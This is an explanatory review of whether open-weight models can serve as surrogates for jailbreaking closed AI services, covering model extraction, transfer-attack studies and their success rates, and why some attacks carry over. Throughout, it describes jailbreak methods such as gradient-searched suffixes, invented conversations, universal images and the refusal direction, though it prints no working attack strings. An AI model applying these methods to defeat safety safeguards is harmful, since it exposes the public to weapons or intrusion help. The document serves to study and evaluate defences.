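# Open-weight models as surrogates for attacking closed AI models, and what resistance to model extraction still protects

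## What is a surrogate model, and why would open weights make stealing one unnecessary?

A closed AI model stays on its provider's servers. Customers send it inputs and receive outputs, but the provider keeps its weights secret. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have refused, and a universal jailbreak is a single one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated judge, human or automated, counts as successful.

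An attacker who wants to jailbreak a closed model (the target model) can prepare the input on a different model that they control, called a surrogate, and then use that input on the target. This is a transfer attack. Older papers call the surrogate a substitute or a proxy. In early attacks on commercial services, attackers made the surrogate themselves by querying the target and training a model on its answers. Today they can download a capable language model for free. If the downloaded model works as well as a surrogate trained on the target's answers, attackers gain little by copying the target, and providers' measures against copying do little to stop them from getting harmful help. This conclusion depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

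### What the weights give an attacker

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes query access, which lets an attacker submit inputs to a service, from model control, which lets an attacker modify a model's parameters. An attacker who downloads a model's weights has model control, and also gets a lot of information that a service withholds.

The gradient matters most to an attacker. He can calculate it from the weights, and it shows how a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower the chance of a given output, so it can guide his search for a jailbreak. Without the weights, he has to try changes and see how the model responds. If the service returns confidence scores with its answers, he can use extra queries to estimate the gradient, but if it returns only the answers, he has less information to work with.

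Trials on the attacker's own machine are also private, and only the cost of computing limits their number. A provider can count queries, flag suspicious ones and close accounts, but it sees nothing of an attacker's offline work until he uses the finished input. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives this as a reason to build a surrogate, which spares the attacker "potentially detectable queries" to the target. He can also read the surrogate's internal states, the values it computes between input and output, and compare those that precede a refusal with those that precede a compliant answer. A service normally exposes none of these states. Some providers also hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer (here called protected reasoning).

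Customers of a closed service, however, reach the model through external safeguards. Safety training changes the weights so that the model itself refuses harmful requests, while external safeguards such as filters, classifiers that read the answers, and account checks can block inputs or outputs. An open-weight surrogate often has safety training of its own, perhaps similar to the target's, which the attacker can practice against, but it does not come with the target's filters. A jailbreak that would defeat the target's safety training may therefore still fail at the service, so a high rate of transfer between two models without filters is weak evidence about a service with strict ones.

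### Three routes to a closed model

The attacker's easiest option is a ready-made surrogate, an open-weight model that he uses unmodified and without any data from the target. He can instead build an extracted surrogate by training a model on the target's answers until it behaves like the target. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Adversarial distillation is distillation from a closed model without its provider's permission. The attacker can also skip the surrogate and use a direct query attack, in which he sends attempts to the target itself and improves them based on its responses.

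MITRE, a US non-profit, already uses these categories in its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. *Use Pre-Trained Model* covers the ready-made surrogate, and *Train Proxy via Replication* covers the extracted one. Their parent entry, *Create Proxy AI Model*, adds the option of training a surrogate on representative data that don't come from the target. That was realistic for small classifiers, but few attackers could pay to train a large language model from scratch. Attackers can also combine these routes. According to MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, an attack should carry over if the surrogate is "close enough" to the target, and an attacker with access to the target can test an input there and use the result to refine the attack.

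Attacking a model through direct queries has become easier in some settings. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against ordinary classifiers. Against a language model, an attacker can use one model to write the attempts and another to judge the target's responses, with only query access to all three. Direct attacks matter to the argument about copying because they need no surrogate of either kind.

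Copying a model through its service also differs from stealing its weight files. A thief with the files has the target itself, with every gradient and internal state. Someone who copies through the service gets an approximation, partly because queries can't always determine the weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that for many networks no number of queries can reveal the exact weights. In the common type of network they consider, multiplying the weights and bias going into a neuron by a positive number *c* and dividing the weights coming out of it by *c* leaves every output unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer. Many sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, and nobody can tell from outside which of them the provider holds.

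The next best thing is a copy that matches the target on every possible input, but that is also out of reach in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3*k* that take on the order of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> queries to extract, where *p* is the number of values each input can take. For 8-bit image pixels *p* is 256, so *k* = 10 requires about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. These networks were built to be hard to extract, and they also recover a functionally equivalent copy of an ordinary two-layer network, given very precise numerical outputs. But extraction from a large modern service means distillation, which yields a model that resembles the target to some degree. Extraction resistance here means measures that make it harder to copy a model through its service. Physical security is still needed to stop someone from stealing the model's files, but it can't stop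 a customer from saving the service's answers.

### Why attackers once had to copy their target

Research on extraction from commercial services began with small models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services that trained models on customers' data and let customers query them for predictions. The researchers trained the target models in their own accounts, then copied them using only queries. On Amazon's service, copying a digit-recognition model took 650 queries and copying one trained on census-type data took 1,485. On BigML's, copying two decision trees took 1,150 and 4,013. Each copy agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested. The services made this easy by returning precise confidence values. For a logistic regression, a simple model with *d* + 1 unknown numbers, each confidence value gives one linear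 equation, so *d* + 1 queries are generally enough to find them all. When the researchers withheld the confidence values, they could still copy several types of model with over 99% agreement, using up to 100 times as many queries. They listed three motives for stealing a model, which were to avoid paying for queries, to learn about private training data, and to learn how to evade a spam or malware detector.

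Papernot, Jha and colleagues acted on the last of these motives in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016; conference version 2017), which demonstrated a working transfer attack. Their target was a classifier of handwritten digits that MetaMind, an online service, had trained on data they uploaded. They knew nothing about its design and saw only the label it gave each image, with no confidence score. They had the target label a small set of images and trained a substitute on the labels. They then made new images by altering the existing ones in the directions that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the target label them, and retrained the substitute, over six rounds. The aim was to learn the target's boundaries between digits with few queries. Finally, they altered test images so that the substitute would misclassify them but a person would still read them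 correctly, and sent these to MetaMind.

The target misclassified 84.24% of them in a run that started with 150 images from a standard test collection. In a second run, the researchers drew 100 starting digits themselves on a laptop trackpad and ended with 6,400 labelled images. The misclassification rate was still 78.72%. Against models on Amazon's and Google's services, with simpler substitutes, the rates were 96.19% and 88.94%. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports that those two attacks took 800 queries.

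The substitutes were poor at reading digits. They scored 81.20% and 67.00% on the test images, while MetaMind measured the target's accuracy at 94.97% on a tenth of the uploaded training images, which it had held out. In a further experiment with traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes produced attacks that transferred at least as well as those from the other two. A surrogate can evidently be worse than its target at the task and still be useful to an attacker, which supports the idea that a somewhat weaker open-weight model might be good enough. This may not apply to jailbreaks, however, because these experiments counted any wrong label as a success, and a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer.

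Papernot and colleagues used the target's own answers to label their surrogate's training data because this was easier than getting labels elsewhere. *Transferability in Machine Learning* states that attacks carried over between models with different designs and training data, provided both models performed the same task. In 2016 each target had its own task. One customer's classifier sorted digits and another's sorted loan applicants, each with its own set of labels, and there was usually no public model that did the same job. An attacker would have needed tens of thousands of labelled examples to train one without querying the target.

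Image recognition was an early exception because attackers could train surrogates on large public collections of labelled photographs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack by Liu and colleagues on Clarifai, a commercial service, that used a group of models trained on one such collection and sent Clarifai no queries during preparation. When the attackers aimed for a specific wrong label, only 18% of their images worked on Clarifai. With general-purpose language models, the exception has become the normal case. A downloadable chat model and a closed one accept the same kind of input and do the same broad range of work, and their developers train them to refuse many of the same requests. The surrogate therefore meets the old requirement of sharing the target's task, at least roughly, before the attacker sends the target any queries.

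### The redundancy argument

The case against the importance of copying can now be set out in steps.

1. An attacker who wants to defeat a closed model's safeguards is better off with a model he controls.
2. Open-weight models give him one for free.
3. Attacks that he prepares on an open-weight model carry over to closed models.
4. A copy of the specific target therefore adds little.
5. Preventing copies therefore protects the public little.

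NIST accepts much of this argument, calling open-weight models feasible vectors for attacks on closed systems because their weights are readily accessible and some jailbreaks found on them transfer. But it also says that preventing model extraction can mitigate later attacks "that depend on the attacker having knowledge of the model architecture and weights". These statements are compatible only if we read "depend" strictly. If an attacker can get what he needs from another model's weights, his attack does not depend on knowing the target's, so resistance to extraction does not mitigate it.

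Comparisons between surrogates and direct queries bear on premise 1. Evidence against that premise would still not support preventing copies, because an attacker who can succeed by querying the target alone doesn't need a surrogate, whether stolen or downloaded. Premise 2 depends on which models developers release and on the capability gap, which is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, measured in ability or in months.

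Measured transfer rates are the evidence for premise 3. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) still treats it as established that attackers can use open models against closed ones. But the premise is too broad as stated. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) finds that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its internal representations mostly do not.

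Step 4 does not follow from the first three, because attacks prepared on a downloaded model may transfer to the target while attacks prepared on a copy of the target may transfer much better. Only experiments that test ready-made and extracted surrogates against the same target can settle this, and at least one result counts against step 4. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that distilling a target's answers to harmless requests into a surrogate made attacks prepared on it more transferable. How much this weakens step 4 depends on how large the gain is and whether an attacker who already has other means would need it.

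### Two uses of a copy

A copy that has learned enough from the target can do the harmful task itself, so the attacker has no reason to go back to the original or defeat its safeguards. Step 5 also wrongly assumes that a copy can be used for harm only by preparing attacks on the original.

Before chat models existed, Jagielski and colleagues made a related distinction between theft, where the adversary wants a model that performs the task well, and reconnaissance, where the adversary wants to learn how the target behaves in order to attack it later. Success at theft is measured by accuracy, the probability that the copy gives the correct answer. Success at reconnaissance is measured by fidelity, the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the target, correct or not. The two goals conflict when the target makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to reproduce mistakes that an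 accurate one has to avoid.

The conflict is sharper when the target has safeguards. An attacker rehearsing a jailbreak wants a copy that refuses the same requests as the target and gives in to the same attacks, and it hardly matters how good the copy is at chemistry. An attacker who wants the copy to do the harmful task needs it to be good at chemistry and would rather not copy the refusals. A downloaded open-weight model can therefore replace the copy for rehearsal only if it resembles the target closely enough for attacks to carry over, and for the harmful task only if it matches what the copy could do. It might meet just one of these requirements, so evidence that jailbreaks transfer well doesn't settle whether providers should worry about the large-scale copying campaigns that some of them have reported.

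## How often do attacks built on open-weight models work on closed ones?

The third premise of the redundancy argument is that attacks prepared on open-weight models also work on closed ones. Published success rates range from zero to 90%, partly because researchers count in different ways. To interpret a rate, readers need to know which model researchers used to prepare the attack (the source), which model they then tried it on (the target), how many cases they tested, and who or what judged the answers. Readers also need the no-attack baseline, which is how often the target gives harmful answers without an attack. Of the teams below that tested recent closed models, only one reports this baseline.

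### The 2023 result and its corrections

The belief that jailbreaks transfer easily owes much to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They used the gradients of Vicuna and Guanaco, open-weight chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, to search for a short string of text that makes a model comply when added to any of many harmful requests. They reported that the strings also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two closed models from OpenAI. If that held in general, anyone with modest computing power could use open-weight models to prepare a single attack that works on every chat service.

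Attack strings built on one set of models do not reliably work on others. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) reran Zou and colleagues' method and tested the resulting strings on 13 open models. They used 25 requests from a cleaned-up version of AdvBench, the collection of harmful instructions used in the original study, and prepared three strings on each of the three groups of source models that had done best in 2023. Llama-Guard, an open model that labels text as harmful or harmless, judged the answers. They measured how much each string increased a model's rate of harmful answers, counting any decrease as zero.

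The strings worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but on six of the 13 the average gain was close to zero. These six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven had learned mainly by imitating example answers. Strings did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, in either direction. Two other attack methods gave equally uneven results.

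Some of the poor transfer occurs because the attack itself works badly on the target. When Meade and colleagues prepared strings directly on the larger Llama 2 model, with full access to its weights, they raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. An attacker with a perfect copy of that model would have gained little from this method, so the poor transfer to it doesn't show that copies are valuable.

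These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Meade and colleagues also repeated part of Zou and colleagues' 2023 experiment with its original setup, using random AdvBench requests and a judge that only matches strings of text, and took the best of three attack strings for each model. They got similar transfer rates on the four models that both teams had results for. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which Zou and colleagues had published no transfer rate, they saw no transfer. They conclude that the two papers' results differ because theirs covers a wider range of targets.

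They leave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely out of their discussion because they could not see what filters OpenAI ran, and OpenAI may have patched both models against published strings. Two other teams tested the method on closed models. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a string on Vicuna-7B with the 2023 method. GPT-3.5 Turbo then gave harmful answers to 30% of requests, Gemini 1.5 Flash to 4%, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2 Flash to none. Their improved method reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, 6% on Gemini 1.5 and 4% on Gemini 2.

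In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same gap when they used Llama-3-8B to build attacks for 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A lightly adapted version of the 2023 method had an average success rate of 46.8% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.8% against GPT-4. Their improvements raised these rates to 72.2% and 13.5%. This family of attacks has achieved high transfer rates mostly against weakly defended models.

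### Recent closed models

Attacks in ordinary language have done better. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) searched automatically for invented conversations that would lead gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to answer 50 requests from HarmBench. It then sent the 40 attacks that had drawn the most harmful answers, unchanged, to five closed models. gpt-oss-120b also judged the closed models' answers, scoring each from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could carry out with modest extra research, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

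On GPT-5, 28 of the 40 attacks scored 4 or more, including 7 that scored 5. Gemini 3 Flash also had 28 attacks score 4 or more, with 9 scoring 5, while the older and smaller GPT-4o mini had 36 and 11. The attacks worked much less often on Anthropic's two Claude models, which each refused outright about 25 times. On Opus 4.7, 7 attacks scored 4 or more and 3 scored 5, and on Sonnet 4.6 the counts were 6 and 2. With so few cases, the uncertainty is wide. If the cases are independent, the 95% interval for the share of attacks scoring 4 or more is about 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and about 9% to 32% for Opus 4.7. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.7, but it could easily explain the difference between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

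These rates apply to attacks that had already succeeded elsewhere. With up to 100 attempts per request, the search got a top-scoring answer from gpt-oss-120b for only 36 of the 50 requests (72%), so some of the 40 attacks presumably share a request. An attacker who started with all 50 requests and dropped those without a top-scoring attack would get an answer from GPT-5 at the lower threshold for at most 28 of the 50 (56%), and at the higher threshold for at most 7 (14%). These rates are still high for someone who has never queried the target before.

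Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues give no baseline for the closed models. On gpt-oss-120b, none of the 50 items drew an answer that scored 4 or more when sent as plain requests, but 48% did when the researchers sent only the last message of each invented conversation, probably because that message already rewords the request. They did not run this comparison on GPT-5, so we don't know how much of its 70% the rewording alone would have achieved.

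Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, tested more closed models and used a smaller source, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They prepared attacks for 169 combinations of risk, setting and type of attack, each in two variants, and sent them to nine closed models without adapting them to any. A separate 14-billion-parameter model, Octopus-SEval-14B, gave each answer an unsafe score between 0 and 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.5 as successes. The averages of the two variants were:

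- 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5
- 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 36.3% on GPT-4o
- 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro

Newer models did not always resist better, as the figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro show. The averages also understate how often a persistent attacker could succeed. On GPT-5.1, one variant succeeded in 25.5% of cases and the other in 40.3%, so trying both would have succeeded in at least 40.3%.

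It is also unclear how much the surrogate contributed. Wu and colleagues trained a model to write jailbreak prompts, then refined those prompts on Qwen. Refinement raised the success rate on one open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 21.4% to 41.2%, but on another, GLM-4-9B-Chat, the rate went from 34.5% to 33.5%. They don't report how the unrefined prompts did on closed models, so we can't tell how much of the 17.5% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 is due to the surrogate.

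Both teams found Claude models the hardest to attack. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training. Wu and colleagues list safety training, filters at the service and model size as possible reasons without choosing among them, and their caution seems right. Both teams tested the closed models through the providers' services, so the rates measure those services as they were on the day of the test, including any filters.

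### What a target does without any attack

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can look for one image that makes the model comply with any harmful request sent with it. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) did not find such images that transferred between models, as they report in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, cite that paper for the point that such images transfer poorly and often fail after minor changes to a model's architecture.

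UltraBreak, a method from Cui and colleagues, did better on open models. They prepared a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on five other open models. It raised the average rate of harmful answers from 6% to 52% on requests from AdvBench and from 41% to 71% on requests from SafeBench. The rate rose less on small commercial models, from 26% to 39% for GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% for Claude 3 Haiku.

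On larger closed models, the image attack did little or nothing to increase harmful answers. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests with the image and 24% without any attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them to 20% with the image and 30% without. All these rates are even numbers, which suggests a test set of 50 requests. If so, the image led to one more harmful answer from GPT-5 and five fewer from Claude. Two older image attacks did no better, leaving GPT-5 at 24% and lowering Claude to 20% and 16%. Without the baseline, a reader would take 26% and 20% as evidence that the attack transfers about as well as the one by Wu and colleagues.

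The choice of requests probably explains much of why a 2025 model with safety training "fails" on a quarter or more of undisguised harmful requests. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of their test on small commercial models, partly to avoid being blacklisted by providers, and they may well have done the same here. Providers are content to let their models answer some of the milder requests, but the judge, an automated classifier from HarmBench, still counts those answers as harmful.

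A high attack success rate can also reflect a high baseline. LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, gave harmful answers to 88% of SafeBench requests under the UltraBreak attack, but it had answered 80% of them with no attack. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues removed the image and kept only the accompanying text, and LLaVA's rate was 92%, so the image, if anything, made the attack less effective on this model. Subtracting the baseline, as Meade and colleagues do, corrects for such cases, but their method counts negative differences as zero, so it would also hide a result like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

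### Images that mislead a model about what it sees

An attacker can also make a vision-language model describe something that is not in an image by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. A service that relies on the model to screen pictures will then act on the false description. These attacks developed directly from earlier ones on digit and photograph classifiers. Safety training has little to do with them, because the model is supposed to describe pictures when asked.

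Ready-made surrogates suit this task well. A vision-language model typically joins an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, to a language model that reads those numbers. Some encoders are public. LLaVA, for instance, uses an encoder called CLIP, so an attacker can download the part of LLaVA they need to fool. The same image might also fool a closed model if its encoder is similar enough, but that has to be tested by experiment.

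Cui and colleagues cite several studies of such attacks, including one by Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) on Google's Bard. Another is by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who claim in their paper's title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, all closed models from OpenAI. Image jailbreaks have had far lower success rates on GPT-5.

The comparison is unfair, though, because a jailbreak has to get past a refusal and then draw out a particular kind of content, while an altered image only has to change the model's description. Researchers also decide how closely that description must match what the attacker wanted, and the success rate will be much higher if one shared object is enough than if the whole scene has to match. The baseline is less of a problem for image attacks, since a model that sees the original picture will seldom name the attacker's chosen subject by accident.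 But a model that misdescribes a picture has not given anyone dangerous knowledge, so even a well-supported 90% success rate would support the third premise only for attacks on perception, and would be little evidence about safeguards against harmful requests.

### What pushes the rates up or down

Reported success rates depend more on how success is defined than on anything else. Judges that match strings tend to count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), who built the StrongREJECT scoring method, found that earlier jailbreak papers had overstated their success. According to Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' summary, this was because many apparent successes were empty or incoherent. On a graded scale, the same GPT-5 answers give a success rate of 70% if nearly complete instructions count and 17.5% if only a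 novice's guide does. Replacing one automated judge with another that applies a similar standard matters much less. When Wu and colleagues did this for attacks on their own source model, the rate for their stronger variant went from 64.5% to 62.7%.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a judge both during and after their search. Its scores decided which conversations to develop further, and it then graded the closed models' answers. Such a search may find conversations whose answers this judge overrates, as well as ones that expose a weakness in the target. The researchers acknowledge that their judge may be biased and leave human checks to future work. Xu and colleagues had people confirm each success after a text filter and GPT-4 Turbo had sorted the answers.

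The success rates also differ in how many attempts they allow per request. Against gpt-oss-120b itself, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues counted a request as answered if any attempt reached a score of 4. The rate was 40% with 10 attempts per request, 74% with 50, and 90% with 100. The 100-attempt rate is realistic for a source model on the attacker's own machine, but the single-attempt rate is more informative for a closed service, where the provider can count attempts.

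Reporting only the best of several runs has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and the adapted 2023 method averaged 46.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. Publishing only the best run could have given a figure well over 60% for the same method. Test sets may also overlap with the material used to prepare the attack. Xu and colleagues tuned their string on 25 requests, then tested it on the full set containing those 25. Their improved method did so poorly on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini that the overlap can hardly have mattered there, but it may have raised the 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

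Many academic studies make transfer look weaker than it is because their teams can afford only small source models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed successful attacks among four open models and found that few from weaker sources worked on gpt-oss-120b: 2% of those from Qwen3-8B, 6% from Llama-3.1-70B and 24% from gpt-oss-20b. Attacks from gpt-oss-120b worked on those three models in 70%, 46% and 72% of cases, respectively. Cui and colleagues also saw transfer improve with a larger source model. They note that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are far larger than the model on which they prepared their image, and that they lacked the computing power to try a bigger one. Their failure on those two targets is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can run the largest open-weight models.

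However, a model's size does not reliably predict how well attacks will transfer from it or to it. Llama-3.1-70B was a poorer source for attacks on gpt-oss-120b than the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In tests by Wu and colleagues, transferred attacks succeeded more often on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 (56.5%) than on the 7-billion-parameter version (41.9%). Success on the source model does not reliably predict transfer either. Of their two attack variants, the one that usually did better on the model it was prepared for did worse on every transfer target. Selecting attacks by how well they worked on the surrogate, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did, may therefore miss some that would have transferred better.

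Old targets make transfer rates misleading in both directions. Xu and colleagues published in 2026 and still tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a reader who remembers only the 82% will overestimate the danger to current services. Averages over many targets can mislead in the same way. Yang and colleagues report an average transfer rate of 50.3% for their method, but that average combines 88.2% on Vicuna with 13.5% on GPT-4. A provider may also have patched an old model against a well-known attack, in which case a low rate today shows only that the provider blocked that attack. Nearly all these experiments also forbid the attacker to refine the attack after trying it on the target, which a real attacker could do.

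The table lists the main results on closed models newer than GPT-3.5. "None" in the baseline column means the team reported no rate for that target without an attack.

| Study | Source model | Closed target | Cases | Judge | No-attack baseline | Rate with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4 | 200, three runs | HarmBench classifier | None | 13.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | About 50 (inferred from the rates) | Text filter, GPT-4 Turbo, people | None | 8% |
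| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5 | About 50 (inferred from the rates) | HarmBench classifier | 24% | 26% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50 (inferred from the rates) | HarmBench classifier | 30% | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.1 | 169, two variants | Octopus-SEval-14B | None | 32.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 3 Pro | 169, two variants | Octopus-SEval-14B | None | 47.5% |
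| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 169, two variants | Octopus-SEval-14B | None | 17.5% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 40, selected | gpt-oss-120b | None | 70% at score 4 or more, 17.5% at score 5 |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3 Flash | 40, selected | gpt-oss-120b | None | 70% at score 4 or more, 22.5% at score 5 |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.7 | 40, selected | gpt-oss-120b | None | 17.5% at score 4 or more, 7.5% at score 5 |

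The table supports a modest version of the third premise, that some attacks prepared on downloadable models succeed against some current closed services without adaptation. It can't be used to rank the source models or to tell whether closed models are becoming safer, because the studies differ in attack method, requests and judge as well as in models. Only two rows include a baseline, and in both the attack achieved almost nothing. Readers cannot work out what the other eight rates would be with a baseline subtracted. No team compared the downloaded surrogate with a copy of the target, so the rates don't show how much better an attacker with a copy would have done.

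## Why do some attacks carry over while others fail?

Transfer rates vary partly because studies count them differently and partly because the attacks themselves differ. Some attacks exploit a feature that most language models share, so an attacker can find them using any downloaded model. Others exploit a quirk of the model they were prepared on, so the attacker needs a surrogate that has the same quirk as the target. Several teams have tried to find out what makes an attack general or specific to one model, and their findings suggest when a copy of the target would help an attacker.

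### Inputs and representations

Language models turn a sentence into internal lists of numbers, called representations, and two models may represent the same sentence differently. An input attack changes the text or picture that a model receives, while a representation attack changes the numbers inside it. Gupta and colleagues argue that input attacks can transfer because models with similar training respond similarly to the same input, but that representation attacks fail on a new model unless its representations line up with those of the original model.

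They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes *f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is the representation of the input *x*, a list of *H* numbers, and *w* is the list of weights that combine those numbers into an output. A second network has representations *Q*<sup>−1</sup>*φ*(*x*) and output weights *Q*<sup>T</sup>*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input changes both outputs by the same amount. But adding a vector *δ* to the representation shifts the first network's output by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *w* · (*Qδ*), which is generally a different amount.

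If *Q* is a random rotation, the strongest representation attack of a given size on the first network is as likely to move the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. On average, the size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(π*H*)) times the original. For *H* = 4,096, the width of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they tested, that is 1.2%. By their formula, the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is below three in a billion.

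Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and no two independently trained models give the same output for every input. The proof shows that two models could be vulnerable to all the same input attacks but almost none of the same representation attacks. Only experiments can show whether this is true of real models.

Their first experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier mistake images of one class for another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the classifiers that had not been attacked. Changes to the representations in the internal layers worked far less well on the others, so a different random seed was enough to defeat most of these attacks. Attacks on the first layer sometimes carried over, possibly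 because the classifiers' representations had not diverged much by that layer.

For language models, researchers tested soft prompts, which are vectors fed straight into the model in place of words. They optimised 80 such vectors on one model and tried them on others of the same width, using eight models in all. Soft prompts that worked on the model they were optimised on almost never increased harmful answers from the others. Success on the original model also varied a lot between runs, which limits what can be concluded from the experiment.

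Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies during training, for a total of 13 models including the original. Attacks prepared on one consistently worked on the others, often at the same rate. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations, where 1 means they point the same way, was above 0.9 for these models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. A measure of the representations' overall structure separated the two groups less well, with scores above 0.99 for the related models but as high as 0.99 for some unrelated pairs.

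Customers of a closed service can't insert vectors into the model, so soft prompts don't directly threaten it. But customers can often upload pictures, and Gupta and colleagues think that pictures act like representation attacks on many vision-language models. In the models they studied, a component called a projector converts the encoded picture into vectors that enter the language model alongside those for the words. Each model learns its own projector, and no two models had similar representations just after it. When the researchers bypassed the projector and optimised the vectors it would normally produce, their attacks transferred.

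This would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues could not transfer image jailbreaks. It fits less easily with UltraBreak, the image from Cui and colleagues that worked on several open models. The two results may be compatible, because Cui and colleagues favoured robust, recognisable patterns such as letters and shapes over fine pixel detail, and different models may process such patterns in similar ways.

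Text attacks on vision-language models also transferred, but unevenly. Gupta and colleagues prepared strings on two models at a time and tested them on 14 others. A single string could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Strings tended to work best on models built around the same language model as the source. The distinction between inputs and representations therefore explains why text attacks can transfer, but not which ones will.

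### What predicts that a text attack will transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable features of attack strings that transfer. They used the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues to make 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then tried each string on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 cases per model.

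Ball and colleagues' measurements rely on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Researchers find it by averaging a model's representations of harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding this vector to the model's representations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. If *v* is this direction, *a* the representation of a request on its own, and *a′* its representation with the attack string added, the string's push away from refusal is *a* · *v* − *a′* · *v*. Ball and colleagues also measured how strongly the request points towards refusal (*a* · *v*) and how far the string moves the representation at right angles to *v*.

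The push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other features at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Requests that already pointed strongly towards refusal were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models, and on Vicuna this mattered more than the push. Sideways movement had smaller effects, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

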